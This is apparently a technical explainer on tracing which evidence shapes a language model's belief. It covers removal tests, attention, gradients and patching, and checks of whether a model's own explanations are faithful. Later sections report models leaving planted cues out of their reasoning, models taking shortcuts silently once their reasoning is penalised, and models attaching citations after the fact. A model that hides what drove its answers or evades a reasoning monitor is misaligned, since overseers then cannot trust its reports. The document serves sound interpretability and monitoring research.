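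4. Run each prompt many times in new conversations, with fresh reasoning each time. Old reasoning would bring back the evidence that the prompt leaves out.
5. Convert each belief to decibans and average them. Set a limit beforehand for answers of 0% and 100%, such as 0.5% and 99.5%, because their log-odds are infinite.
6. Calculate the leave-one-out scores, the Shapley values and the interactions between pairs. The Shapley values must add up to the difference between the belief with all the evidence and the belief with none.
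7. Repeat with at least one other way of removing the evidence, and report the range.

Running each of the eight prompts for the three warehouse reports twenty times takes 160 calls. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 3 dB, the standard error is about 0.5 dB for each Shapley value and about 0.9 dB for each leave-one-out score. This precision is enough to distinguish B's −1.5 dB from zero. Shapley values are more precise here because each uses all eight prompts, while a leave-one-out score uses only two.

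The investigator can then compare the results with what the evidence warrants, +6.0 dB for A and −3.0 dB for B. Judging by the Shapley values alone, the model gave A too much weight and B too little. The full table shows that it weighed each report correctly on its own, so the whole 3 dB error arose when it combined them.

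## Attribution from attention weights, gradients and internal interventions

Removal tests take many model calls, even for the three warehouse reports. A single run of an open-weight model produces the attention weights and hidden states that connect each report to the answer. These weights and states can sometimes show which reports mattered, but only after someone has checked them against the effects of removing or changing something.

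### Why a large attention weight can mean little

A token's contribution to an attention head's output depends on the size of its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.7 to the start of the prompt, 0.2 to report A and 0.1 to report B, and the value vectors have sizes of 0.1, 1 and 1. The contributions then have sizes of 0.07, 0.2 and 0.1, so the start of the prompt contributes the least despite getting most of the attention.

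In real models, many attention heads send much of their attention to a token with hardly any content, often the first one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, calls such a token an attention sink and defines it by the mismatch between how much attention it receives and how much it contributes to the output. According to *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the value vector at the sink is usually 3–10 times smaller than a typical one in the same head. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in several vision-language models, sinks received 29–77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3–16% of the output's magnitude.

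Sinks can still affect the result, so an investigator can't simply ignore them. *Contribution Weights* (2026) set the first token's value to zero in most layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the results suggest that this sink normally suppresses information from other tokens.

Multiplying each weight by the size of the value would solve only part of the problem. Later layers can cancel what a head has added to the hidden state. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limitation of their own method in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. Hidden states also mix information across positions. By the middle layers, the state at a token in report B may contain information from the earlier report A, so attention to B's position can bring in A's content. The final token can also get A's information from later tokens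 without attending to A's position. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives these indirect routes as a reason not to treat attention as a measure of influence. Tracing attention through all the layers helps somewhat. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites work by Abnar and Zuidema in which this agreed better with removal scores than raw attention did.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

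Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights often don't explain a model's predictions. They found that the weights correlated poorly with gradients, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected the same year. According to *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), they argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only possible one.

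The disagreement is partly about what an explanation has to do. If it only has to describe one way the model could have reached its prediction, the existence of other ways is no objection. But if it has to identify the evidence the model used, Jain and Wallace's findings are a serious problem for treating attention weights as explanations.

Most of the early experiments used text classifiers. Current language models have hundreds or thousands of heads with different functions, so it is more useful to know which heads' weights predict the effects of removal than to judge attention as a whole. In the ContextCite experiments, averaging attention weights over all heads worked well for some models and very badly for others.

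### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use removal experiments to find the informative heads. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient θ and scores a piece of text by

score = Σ θ × attention from that head to the text

The sum covers every head in every layer. The attention is the total weight on the text's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. They find the coefficients in three steps:

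1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's responses to them.
2. For each prompt, run 32 random removal tests like ContextCite's, but hide single tokens instead of sentences.
3. Fit the coefficients so that the total score of the visible tokens follows the log-odds of the response as closely as possible.

After that, scoring a new response does not require altered prompts. In one example, the small model Phi-3.5-mini processed a report on a football game and output the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. AT2 gave high scores to words related to that output, while averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word.

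In tests on summarization and question answering, AT2 predicted the effects of removing parts of the context about as well as ContextCite did using many altered prompts for each response. It consistently did better than averaged attention and a gradient method. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

Once fitted, AT2 takes less than half the time of one ordinary model call, but fitting it requires about 64,000 calls. ContextCite uses 32 calls per response, so AT2 starts to save computation after about 2,000 responses. AT2 would therefore suit someone auditing a system that answers questions all day, but removal takes less computation for a single warehouse file.

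AT2 has the same weaknesses as the removal scores it is trained on. Like ContextCite, it can't represent the interaction between reports A and B. A passage can also score low because the model had already learned its content, as Trinh and colleagues point out about removal methods.

Counter-evidence is a further problem because attention weights are never negative. A head that attends to anything about the cause of the fire might give equal weight to A, which raises the belief, and B, which lowers it. AT2 can give that head a negative coefficient, but the coefficient applies to everything the head attends to. AT2 could therefore score B correctly only if some heads attend mainly to counter-evidence. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry tested whether AT2 explains responses, but not whether it explains changes in belief.

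### Gradients

A gradient shows how quickly the output would change if a token's vector changed very slightly. One backward pass gives the gradient for every token, but *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such scores assume an infinitesimal change, and removing a report is a large one. The gradient can differ greatly from the effect of removal when the output has levelled off. For a belief with probability *p*, the gradient of *p* with respect to its log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.01 at 99%. The same evidence can therefore seem about 25 times less influential at 99% than at 50%. Using log-odds as the output avoids this, but similar levelling off can happen inside the network. For example, two copies of report A could both score near zero, as they do with leave-one-out.

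A method called integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between a blank input and the real one:

score = (token's vector − blank vector) · average gradient along the way

The result depends on what counts as blank. Some other methods pass scores back through the network layer by layer. On 60 real failures in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), these methods identified the tokens behind an error more efficiently than plain gradients, which spread their scores over more of the text. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) report that their new gradient scores beat established ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

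### Activation patching

Researchers can also change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. This takes extra runs, but it tests whether a particular part of the model matters. Activation patching copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. For report B, the steps would be:

1. Write two versions of the file that differ only in whether the neighbour recalls that the power was "off" or "on". Both need the same number of tokens.
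2. Run the model on each version, record its belief in log-odds, and save the hidden states from the "off" version.
3. Run the "on" version again, but replace the hidden state at one token and layer with the saved one.
4. Calculate how much of the difference between the two versions the replacement restores:

restored share = (patched − on) / (off − on)

5. Repeat for other tokens and layers.

Suppose the belief without report A is −3 dB in the "off" version and +3 dB in the "on" version. If the patch changes +3 to −1 dB, it restores (−1 − 3)/(−3 − 3), or 67%, of the difference. That state is enough to carry most of the report's effect, but it may not be necessary, because another state could carry the same information. The restored shares for different states can also add up to more than 100%.

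Testing every component this way takes many runs, so researchers often estimate the results with gradients. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead learns which heads and neurons to keep and does better than gradient methods on most of its tests.

### Blocking attention

Attention blocking, also called attention knockout, cuts the connection between chosen tokens. The investigator sets the attention score for that connection to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, and measures how the output changes. *Map the Flow* (2025) uses the percentage change in the answer's probability. For a belief, a change in log-odds is easier to compare with other results.

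Blocking attention to one report raises the remaining weights, because they must still add up to one. If reports A and B each have a weight of 0.2, blocking B raises A's weight to 0.25, so some of the change in belief may come from A's greater influence. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore recommends control tests that block other kinds of connection in the same layers.

The effect of blocking also depends on which layers are blocked. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), blocking the last token's access to the subject of a factual statement consistently hurt performance in the later middle layers. Blocking access to a report in the wrong layers could therefore make it look as if the model didn't use the report when it did.

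Even blocking attention to a word in every layer can fail to show that the model uses it, if the block covers only the last token. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a model that reads images had to answer with a letter that depended on an earlier word for a shape. Stopping the last token from attending to that word left the answer unchanged in 99.7% of cases, because the tokens in between also carried the information. Stopping only the tokens in between left it unchanged in 90.6%. Either path was usually enough to produce the same answer, so blocking one at a time would make both seem unimportant.

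The same leak complicated Park and colleagues' test of withdrawn support. To remove report B completely, the investigator has to stop every later token from attending to it in every layer, as AT2's training does for the text it hides. This has the same effect as deleting the report, except that the other reports keep their positions.

### Attention can change without changing behaviour

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help to relay information through a sentence. They added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens in four small models and checked whether the models' behaviour changed. At the highest setting, the tokens received 16–24% more attention.

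Performance didn't improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and it got worse in LLaMA-3.2-3B, though the 3B result comes from only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 at longer ones, with little net change. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly reflects processing that happens elsewhere, and that these tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain.

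That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The experiment confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but much of the improvement that failed to appear was expected at distances of 40–90 tokens. It also directed attention toward words like "of" rather than evidence. Guo and colleagues had more success when they redirected attention toward the relevant statement in a conversation.

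Dangal and Shakya also compared how quickly attention fades with distance and how well models find a name among three distractors.

| Model | Fall in attention at 80 tokens | Right name ranked above all distractors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 90% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 84.0% |

They say fading attention doesn't predict success, but in this table the model whose attention fades least does best and the one whose attention fades most does worst. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, especially as GPT-2 is about a tenth the size of the others. A better argument for their view is that LLaMA-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B both became more accurate as the distance grew, even though their attention fell. However, increasing the distance also changed the spacing between the target and the distractors.

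### Turning attention down recovered only some answers

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but models often said no when X was false, apparently because they checked whether X was true instead of answering the question. Telling them not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions.

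For false claims, attention from the prompt's last token to the claim was higher when the model answered wrongly. This was true of all ten models, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the claim received 2.2% of the last token's attention before wrong answers and 1.6% before right ones.

To test whether the extra attention caused the errors, they reduced attention to the claim while the model wrote its answer. Llama 3.1 8B's combined accuracy on true and false claims rose from 73.9% to 82.4%. It remained almost as good at judging whether the claims were true, so it hadn't simply become more likely to choose the first option. But no other model gained more than about one point, and Llama 3.2 3B lost 2.4 points. Some of these other models were already above 94% and had little room to improve, but others were below 65%.

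The method makes a partial recovery likely. Nguyen and Salim note that the tokens in the prompt still attended to one another, so their hidden states kept information about the claim. The block also began only after the last token of the prompt, whose attention they had measured. That token produces the first word of the answer, so the model began its answer with its attention to the claim unchanged. The small gains therefore don't show that attention to the claim was harmless in the other nine models.

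### A model's belief can change what it attends to

When attention and belief change together, the belief may be driving the attention. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied whether models take back wrong answers without being prompted. For example, they asked for a politician born in New York City and had the model continue after the answer "Hillary Clinton". They used only wrong answers that the model recognised as wrong when asked separately. The three main models took back at most 26% of these.

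Yang and Jia trained a probe on unrelated true and false answers. Its output predicted whether the model would retract an answer better than whether the answer was correct. They then steered the models at the last token of the answer. Steering toward "this is wrong" raised attention to the answer by 0.03–0.04 on average, while steering toward "this is right" lowered it slightly. Investigators therefore can't assume that strong attention to a report produced the belief.

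They used patching to find out how the steering worked, copying either attention weights or value vectors from a steered run into an unsteered one. This table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the word "is" added after each answer so that the model had to continue.

| Copied from the run steered toward "wrong" | Wrong answers taken back, birthplace questions | Wrong answers taken back, questions about celebrities' children |
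|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.4% | 14.3% |
| Attention weights | 59.4% | 15.7% |
| Value vectors | 97.8% | 55.7% |
| Full steering, for comparison | 97.2% | 82.3% |

The value vectors had a much larger effect, and the other two models showed the same pattern. But the comparison favours the values, because Yang and Jia copied them in every layer and copied weights in only 48 of this model's 1,024 heads. They had also added the steering vector at the token whose values they copied, so those values carried it directly. The results show that steering can work with almost no contribution from the weights in those 48 heads, but they don't show that weights matter less than values in general.

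Steering also didn't make the model better at recognising its mistakes. On the birthplace questions, steering Llama toward "this is wrong" made it take back nearly as many right answers as wrong ones.

### Testing highlights against known evidence

Sun and colleagues compared four methods that highlight important words, using cases where they knew which text the model had relied on. For example, a model that normally places the football club Newport County in Newport might be given a passage that puts it in Ankara. If it answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage. Another version adds a second passage with a different false location, such as Calgary, to test whether the highlights fall on the passage the model used.

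They tested five models with up to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. The methods were:

- ablation, which replaces each token in turn with a padding token
- integrated gradients
- last-layer attention, which shows the weights of the most influential head in the last layer
- MechLight, which searches all layers for the head that most favours the model's answer over a rival answer, then shows that head's attention weights.

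The table's middle columns show how much the highlights reduced uncertainty about the model's source. The last column is the average of 1/rank for the answer word, so it would be 1 if the word always ranked first and 0.5 if it always ranked second.

| Method | Memory or passage? | Which of two passages? | Finding the answer word in one passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.35 |
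| Ablation | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | About 9% | Less than ablation | 0.31 |
| Last-layer attention | About 9% | Less than ablation | 0.15 |

MechLight did best overall. Ablation came second, but its results varied widely between models and datasets. Even with the best result, about three quarters of the uncertainty remains. All the methods were less accurate on longer passages.

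MechLight and last-layer attention both show the attention weights of a single head and differ only in how they choose it. Attention weights can be informative if the method finds the right heads. This fits the results for AT2, which Sun and colleagues didn't test.

MechLight needs a rival answer, which an investigator may not have for an open question. For a belief, the two answers can be "true" and "false". The difference between their logits is the log-odds of the belief, so MechLight's first step would estimate how much each attention head directly raises or lowers those log-odds. This gives the sign of the head's total contribution, but the attention weights MechLight displays still wouldn't show which reports raised the log-odds and which lowered them.

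*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares ways to detect when a model relies on memory instead of retrieved text, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gradient size scored 0.500, while attention to the retrieved text scored 0.846 on a Mistral model and 0.784 on a Llama model. A method that compares each layer's predicted words with and without the text averaged 0.859. Attention may have done better here than in the test by Sun and colleagues because a separate attention value was kept for every layer.

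### Position biases in the highlights

When Sun and colleagues used two long passages, ablation and integrated gradients tended to rank the later one, which was nearer the question, higher. MechLight and last-layer attention tended to rank the earlier one higher. Swapping the passages didn't remove these biases, so the content didn't cause them. No method ranked the passage the model had used above the other in every combination of model and dataset.

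Sun and colleagues can't tell whether these biases come from the models or the attribution methods. The methods erred in opposite directions when explaining the same answers, so the models' sensitivity to position probably isn't the whole explanation.

For the warehouse file, an investigator could put report A before report B, then after it, and score both versions with MechLight and ablation. If both methods rank A first in both orders, position is unlikely to explain the result. If the ranking changes with the order while the belief stays at 0.80, the highlights probably reflect position more than influence. If the belief changes too, the order affects the model itself, and the investigator should repeat the removal tests in each order.

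## Checking the model's own account of its evidence

Asking the model which reports it relied on takes far less work than any of these tests, but a reasonable-sounding answer can be wrong. About the warehouse fire, it might write, "The melted wiring points to an electrical fault. The power cut lowers my estimate a little, so I'd put it at 80%." In the removal tests, however, this model answered 80% whether or not the file included the neighbour's report of the power cut.

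A faithful explanation names what produced the output. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether an explanation seems coherent to people) and utility (whether it helps them). Readers can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but checking faithfulness requires an experiment.

| The model's account | What would make it faithful | How to test it |
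|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | It mentions the evidence that changed the answer, and the answer depends on its steps | Add a cue that changes the answer and look for it in the reasoning |
| A citation | The cited document influenced the statement | Alter the document and see whether the statement changes |
| An answer to "which evidence changed your mind?" | Removing the named evidence would change the belief more than removing the rest | Remove each in turn |

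### Planting a cue

The standard test of written reasoning goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). It has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours another answer, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A".
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the cued answer.
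4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues found that cues changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning made models exploit the cues more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

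*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 newer open-weight models, released up to early 2026, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs that contained a cue. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family and its training than on size. When the cue was a user's opinion, models acknowledged it in 53.9% of cases.

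These rates depend heavily on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Young applied three classification methods to the same cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For cues based on a user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the 53.9% is a very rough figure.

Chance switches are another source of error. Suppose a model switches to answer A in 20% of runs with the cue and in 4% of runs with a neutral sentence in its place. About a fifth of the switches would then have happened without the cue, and reasoning that omits the cue in those cases isn't leaving out a cause of the switch. This test therefore needs runs with neutral text as much as a test of position does.

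Which text the investigator reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases where a cue changed the answer and sorts them by whether keywords from the cue appear in the reasoning or in the final response to the user.

| Where the cue appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.4% |
| Only in the final response | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

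Someone who saw only the final response would miss the cue about two thirds of the time. Young found a similar gap and suggests that models recognise the cue's influence but suppress it in their responses. Some of the gap would have a less worrying explanation, since a final response is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning. Counting keywords can also overstate how often models admit the cue's influence, because reasoning such as "the professor thinks it's A, but professors can be wrong" contains the keyword without admitting any influence.

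### Did the model need the cue?

When a model leaves out the cue, its stated reasoning may still be true, because the cue may only have suggested an answer that the model then worked out properly. If a colleague mentions a rare disease and a doctor confirms it with a blood test, the doctor can reasonably cite only the test. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that may show this effect. In 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but less than 2% of helpful ones. A helpful hint often points to an answer that the model could have reached without it, so many of these omissions may be harmless.

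The objection is weaker for the cases the planted-cue test counts, because the test counts only answers that switched when the cue was added. Apart from chance switches, the model would have answered differently without the cue. If the cue pointed to a wrong answer, there was also no sound derivation of that answer for the model to find. Even if an omission isn't a lie, a reader of the reasoning would be wrong about what the answer depended on.

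A cue in the prompt can also change how much the model's answer depends on its written steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examines 100 questions with a cue. The model switched to the cued answer on 58 of them, had already given that answer without the cue on 37 and resisted the cue on 5. Adding the cue sharply reduced the number of steps that the answer depended on, even on the 37 questions where the answer stayed the same. The number hardly changed on the five questions where the model resisted, but five cases are too few to rely on.

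The mediation test used for attribution can help settle particular cases. The investigator gives the model its earlier reasoning without the cue, but should first cut any sentence that states the final answer, since the model could copy it. If the model still gives the cued answer, the reasoning is enough to produce that answer and omits only where the idea came from. If the model returns to its original answer, the cue was influencing the answer directly.

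### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

Cues are artificial, and the evidence in most files is a legitimate reason to change an answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested reasoning about ordinary documents instead. Eight models received factual questions and a document that contradicted the truth. In one version, the model answered first and then saw the document. In another, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

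For obscure facts, the same model gave opposite answers in the two versions 71 times. The reasoning in these pairs had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same answer and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions. In one pair, the document called Tsutomu Seki a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both times that Seki was a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it partly accepted the document in one case and rejected it in the other.

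Jeripity Venkata concludes that such reasoning mostly displays knowledge and that the logical argument is the wrong thing to monitor. However, the comparison left out phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge". A faithful account would change those phrases, because the model had the same facts both times but followed a different source. The similarity score therefore can't show whether the models reported their choice of source correctly. It does show that a reader can learn very little about which source prevailed from a list of relevant facts.

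The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On obscure questions, this rating was slightly higher when the model had known the answer before it saw the document. The correlation was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation, so a single rating is of little use for telling whether the model already knew the answer.

### Training that penalises the mention

A model's written reasoning becomes a worse guide to its behavior if training penalizes what the reasoning reveals. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts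 became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The fall in vocabulary overstates the decline in openly mentioned shortcuts. If shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and took 11 silently. By the end there were 126, of which it mentioned about 80 and took 46 silently. Openly mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones quadrupled. Someone monitoring only the vocabulary would have thought shortcuts were becoming much rarer.

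The use of these words stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader. This supports the penalty as the cause, although both runs were small. Hiding the reasoning may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports toy experiments in which penalising a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output also removed the mention from its reasoning.

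The same thing could happen with evidence. If a developer penalised a model for writing "the user thinks it was the wiring", the model might learn to leave out the remark and still defer to the user. A planted-cue result may not hold after further training, especially training that scores what the model writes.

### Citations that support and citations that explain

A citation can be correct without being faithful. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) defines a faithful citation as one whose document causally influenced the statement. Correct and faithful citations correspond to corroborative and contributive attribution, respectively, applied to sources that the model itself names.

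| | The document influenced the statement | It had no influence |
|---|---|---|
| **It supports the statement** | The inspector's report led the model to mention melted wiring | The model knew about the fire from training and attached a report that fits |
| **It doesn't support the statement** | The model misread the surveyor's report and cites it for a fire in the roof | The model cites a page at random |

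Most readers check a citation by opening the document and seeing whether it supports the statement. This check can't distinguish the two cases in the first row. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the statement is true, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the model would say if the document changed.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how often models write an answer first and then attach a passage that looks close enough. On questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful. They also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. The agents attached citations after the fact about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more often. This isn't surprising, because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether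 the citation is faithful.

To test a citation, an investigator can change a detail in the cited document, such as the room where the inspector found the wiring, and ask for a new answer. If the cited statement changes to match, the model used the document. Deletion is less conclusive if another document contains the same information. The investigator should also change a document that the model didn't cite.

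When an agent does its own searching, documents to consider for this second test can be found in its log. *DiagChain* (2026), the benchmark that separates observed from cited evidence, has agents reconstruct the steps of a cyberattack. If a document appears in the log but not in the citations, it may have been irrelevant, or the agent may have relied on it without saying so. Only a test that alters or removes the document can distinguish the two cases.

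### When a model fails a step but uses the document

A model can get a reasoning step wrong when asked about it, even though the document for that step affects its final answer. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) used questions that require two documents, often in different languages. One question asks which government position the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* held. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second gives her position, chief of protocol. Meng et al. discarded questions that the models could answer with either document missing.

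They then asked Google's Gemma 3 27B about each step separately. Among the questions it had answered correctly as a whole, the model failed only the first step in 33% of cases when the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, and in 7% when everything was in English. In these cases, someone reading the separate answers would think the model had got nothing useful from the first document.

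Meng and colleagues erased the documents word by word and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. Even when the model had failed the first step, the first document accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined effect, which showed that the model still used it. Adding distracting documents on topics similar to the first document's also lowered performance sharply.

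Meng and colleagues call these cases unfaithful, but the model hadn't claimed to reason through those steps. It had failed a separate question, which is weak evidence about how it handled the original one. Some failures may also come from the language of the answer. Gemma often answered the full questions in the wrong language when they were in Chinese, and a name in the wrong script could count as an error on the first step too. Still, the result is a useful reason not to treat a failed sub-question as proof that a document had no influence. The reverse inference is also unsafe, because in up to 18% of wrong answers, the model got both steps right when asked separately.

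### Training a model to name the right words

If removal tests can identify the influential evidence, they can also supply examples of faithful explanations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried this with two versions of Tulu 2, an older open model. They blanked out each word of a short text in turn and found the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's prediction. For "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". They then trained the model to explain its predictions by either listing the word, blanking it out, or changing it so that the prediction would flip.

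The test gives the edited text back to the model in a new conversation. An explanation counts as faithful if the prediction changes. The table shows the share of faithful one-word explanations before and after training for the 13-billion-parameter version.

| Style of explanation | Sentiment of a post | Whether one sentence follows from another | Topic of a news story |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
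| Blank it out | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Change it | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

The scores look low partly because many predictions don't depend on any single word. On the sentiment task, blanking out the most influential word flipped only 30.4% of predictions in a sample of the training data. Because there are only two possible answers, blanking out a different word could not have flipped any of the rest, so 30.4% is the highest possible score. The score for listing the word rose from about 46% of that maximum to 84%. A model asked to name the one report that changed its answer faces the same difficulty when either of two reports would have been enough to change it.

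The improvement carried over to some new settings. Models trained to list a word in the sentiment task also got better at the other two styles of explanation. On the other tasks, their scores for listing words rose by 7.2 and 4.4 percentage points. Models trained in the other two styles didn't reliably improve on new tasks. When explanations could contain several words, only the listing style improved consistently.

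Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had just learned a list of words that usually matter. The model trained on sentiment named words such as "not" and "hate" in sentiment text but "Iraq" and "Google" in news stories, so it hadn't memorised a fixed list. It could still have learned what kinds of words matter to classifiers in general, and nothing about its own predictions. One way to check would be to train a second model on the same explanations and see whether it predicts the first model's influential words as well as the first model does.

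Other training methods use planted cues. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to acknowledge the influence of cues before reinforcement learning begins. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares the model's answers with and without a cue, then has the reasoning rewritten to state whether the cue changed the answer. Both methods teach the model to report an influence that someone has already measured. A model trained this way may not report the influence of ordinary evidence, such as a neighbour's recollection in a long file.

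Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, found that different faithfulness measures can give substantially different results for the same explanations. An explanation that passes a deletion test should therefore also be checked with an alteration test.

### Testing the account of the warehouse fire

An investigator can use the model's account as a hypothesis about what removal will show:

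1. Write down what each claim predicts. "The power cut lowers my estimate" predicts that the estimate will rise when report B is removed.
2. Choose a rival that the account doesn't name. It could be a document that the model opened but didn't cite, a user's opinion, or something that appears in text decoded from the hidden states.
3. Remove the named evidence, the rival, and then both, with the same precautions as in any removal test.
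4. Repeat with altered evidence in place of removed evidence.

| Named evidence removed | Rival removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief changes | No change | The account is right about this evidence |
| Belief changes | Belief changes | The account is incomplete |
| No change | Belief changes | The account names the wrong evidence |
| No change | No change | Either piece may be enough, or the model may be relying on something else, so check the result with both removed |

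In the warehouse case, the earlier removal results support what the model wrote about the melted wiring but not what it wrote about the power cut. Suppose the rival is a remark by the user, "I think it was the wiring". If removing that remark lowered the estimate from 0.80 to 0.70, the model's account would also have left out something that affected the estimate.

A test on one file can't show whether the model's accounts are generally reliable, so the investigator could repeat it on fifty files and count how many predictions hold. A second model should see the same files and answers, without the first model's accounts, and guess which evidence mattered. If its guesses are right as often as the first model's predictions, the accounts provide no special insight into how the first model reached its answers.
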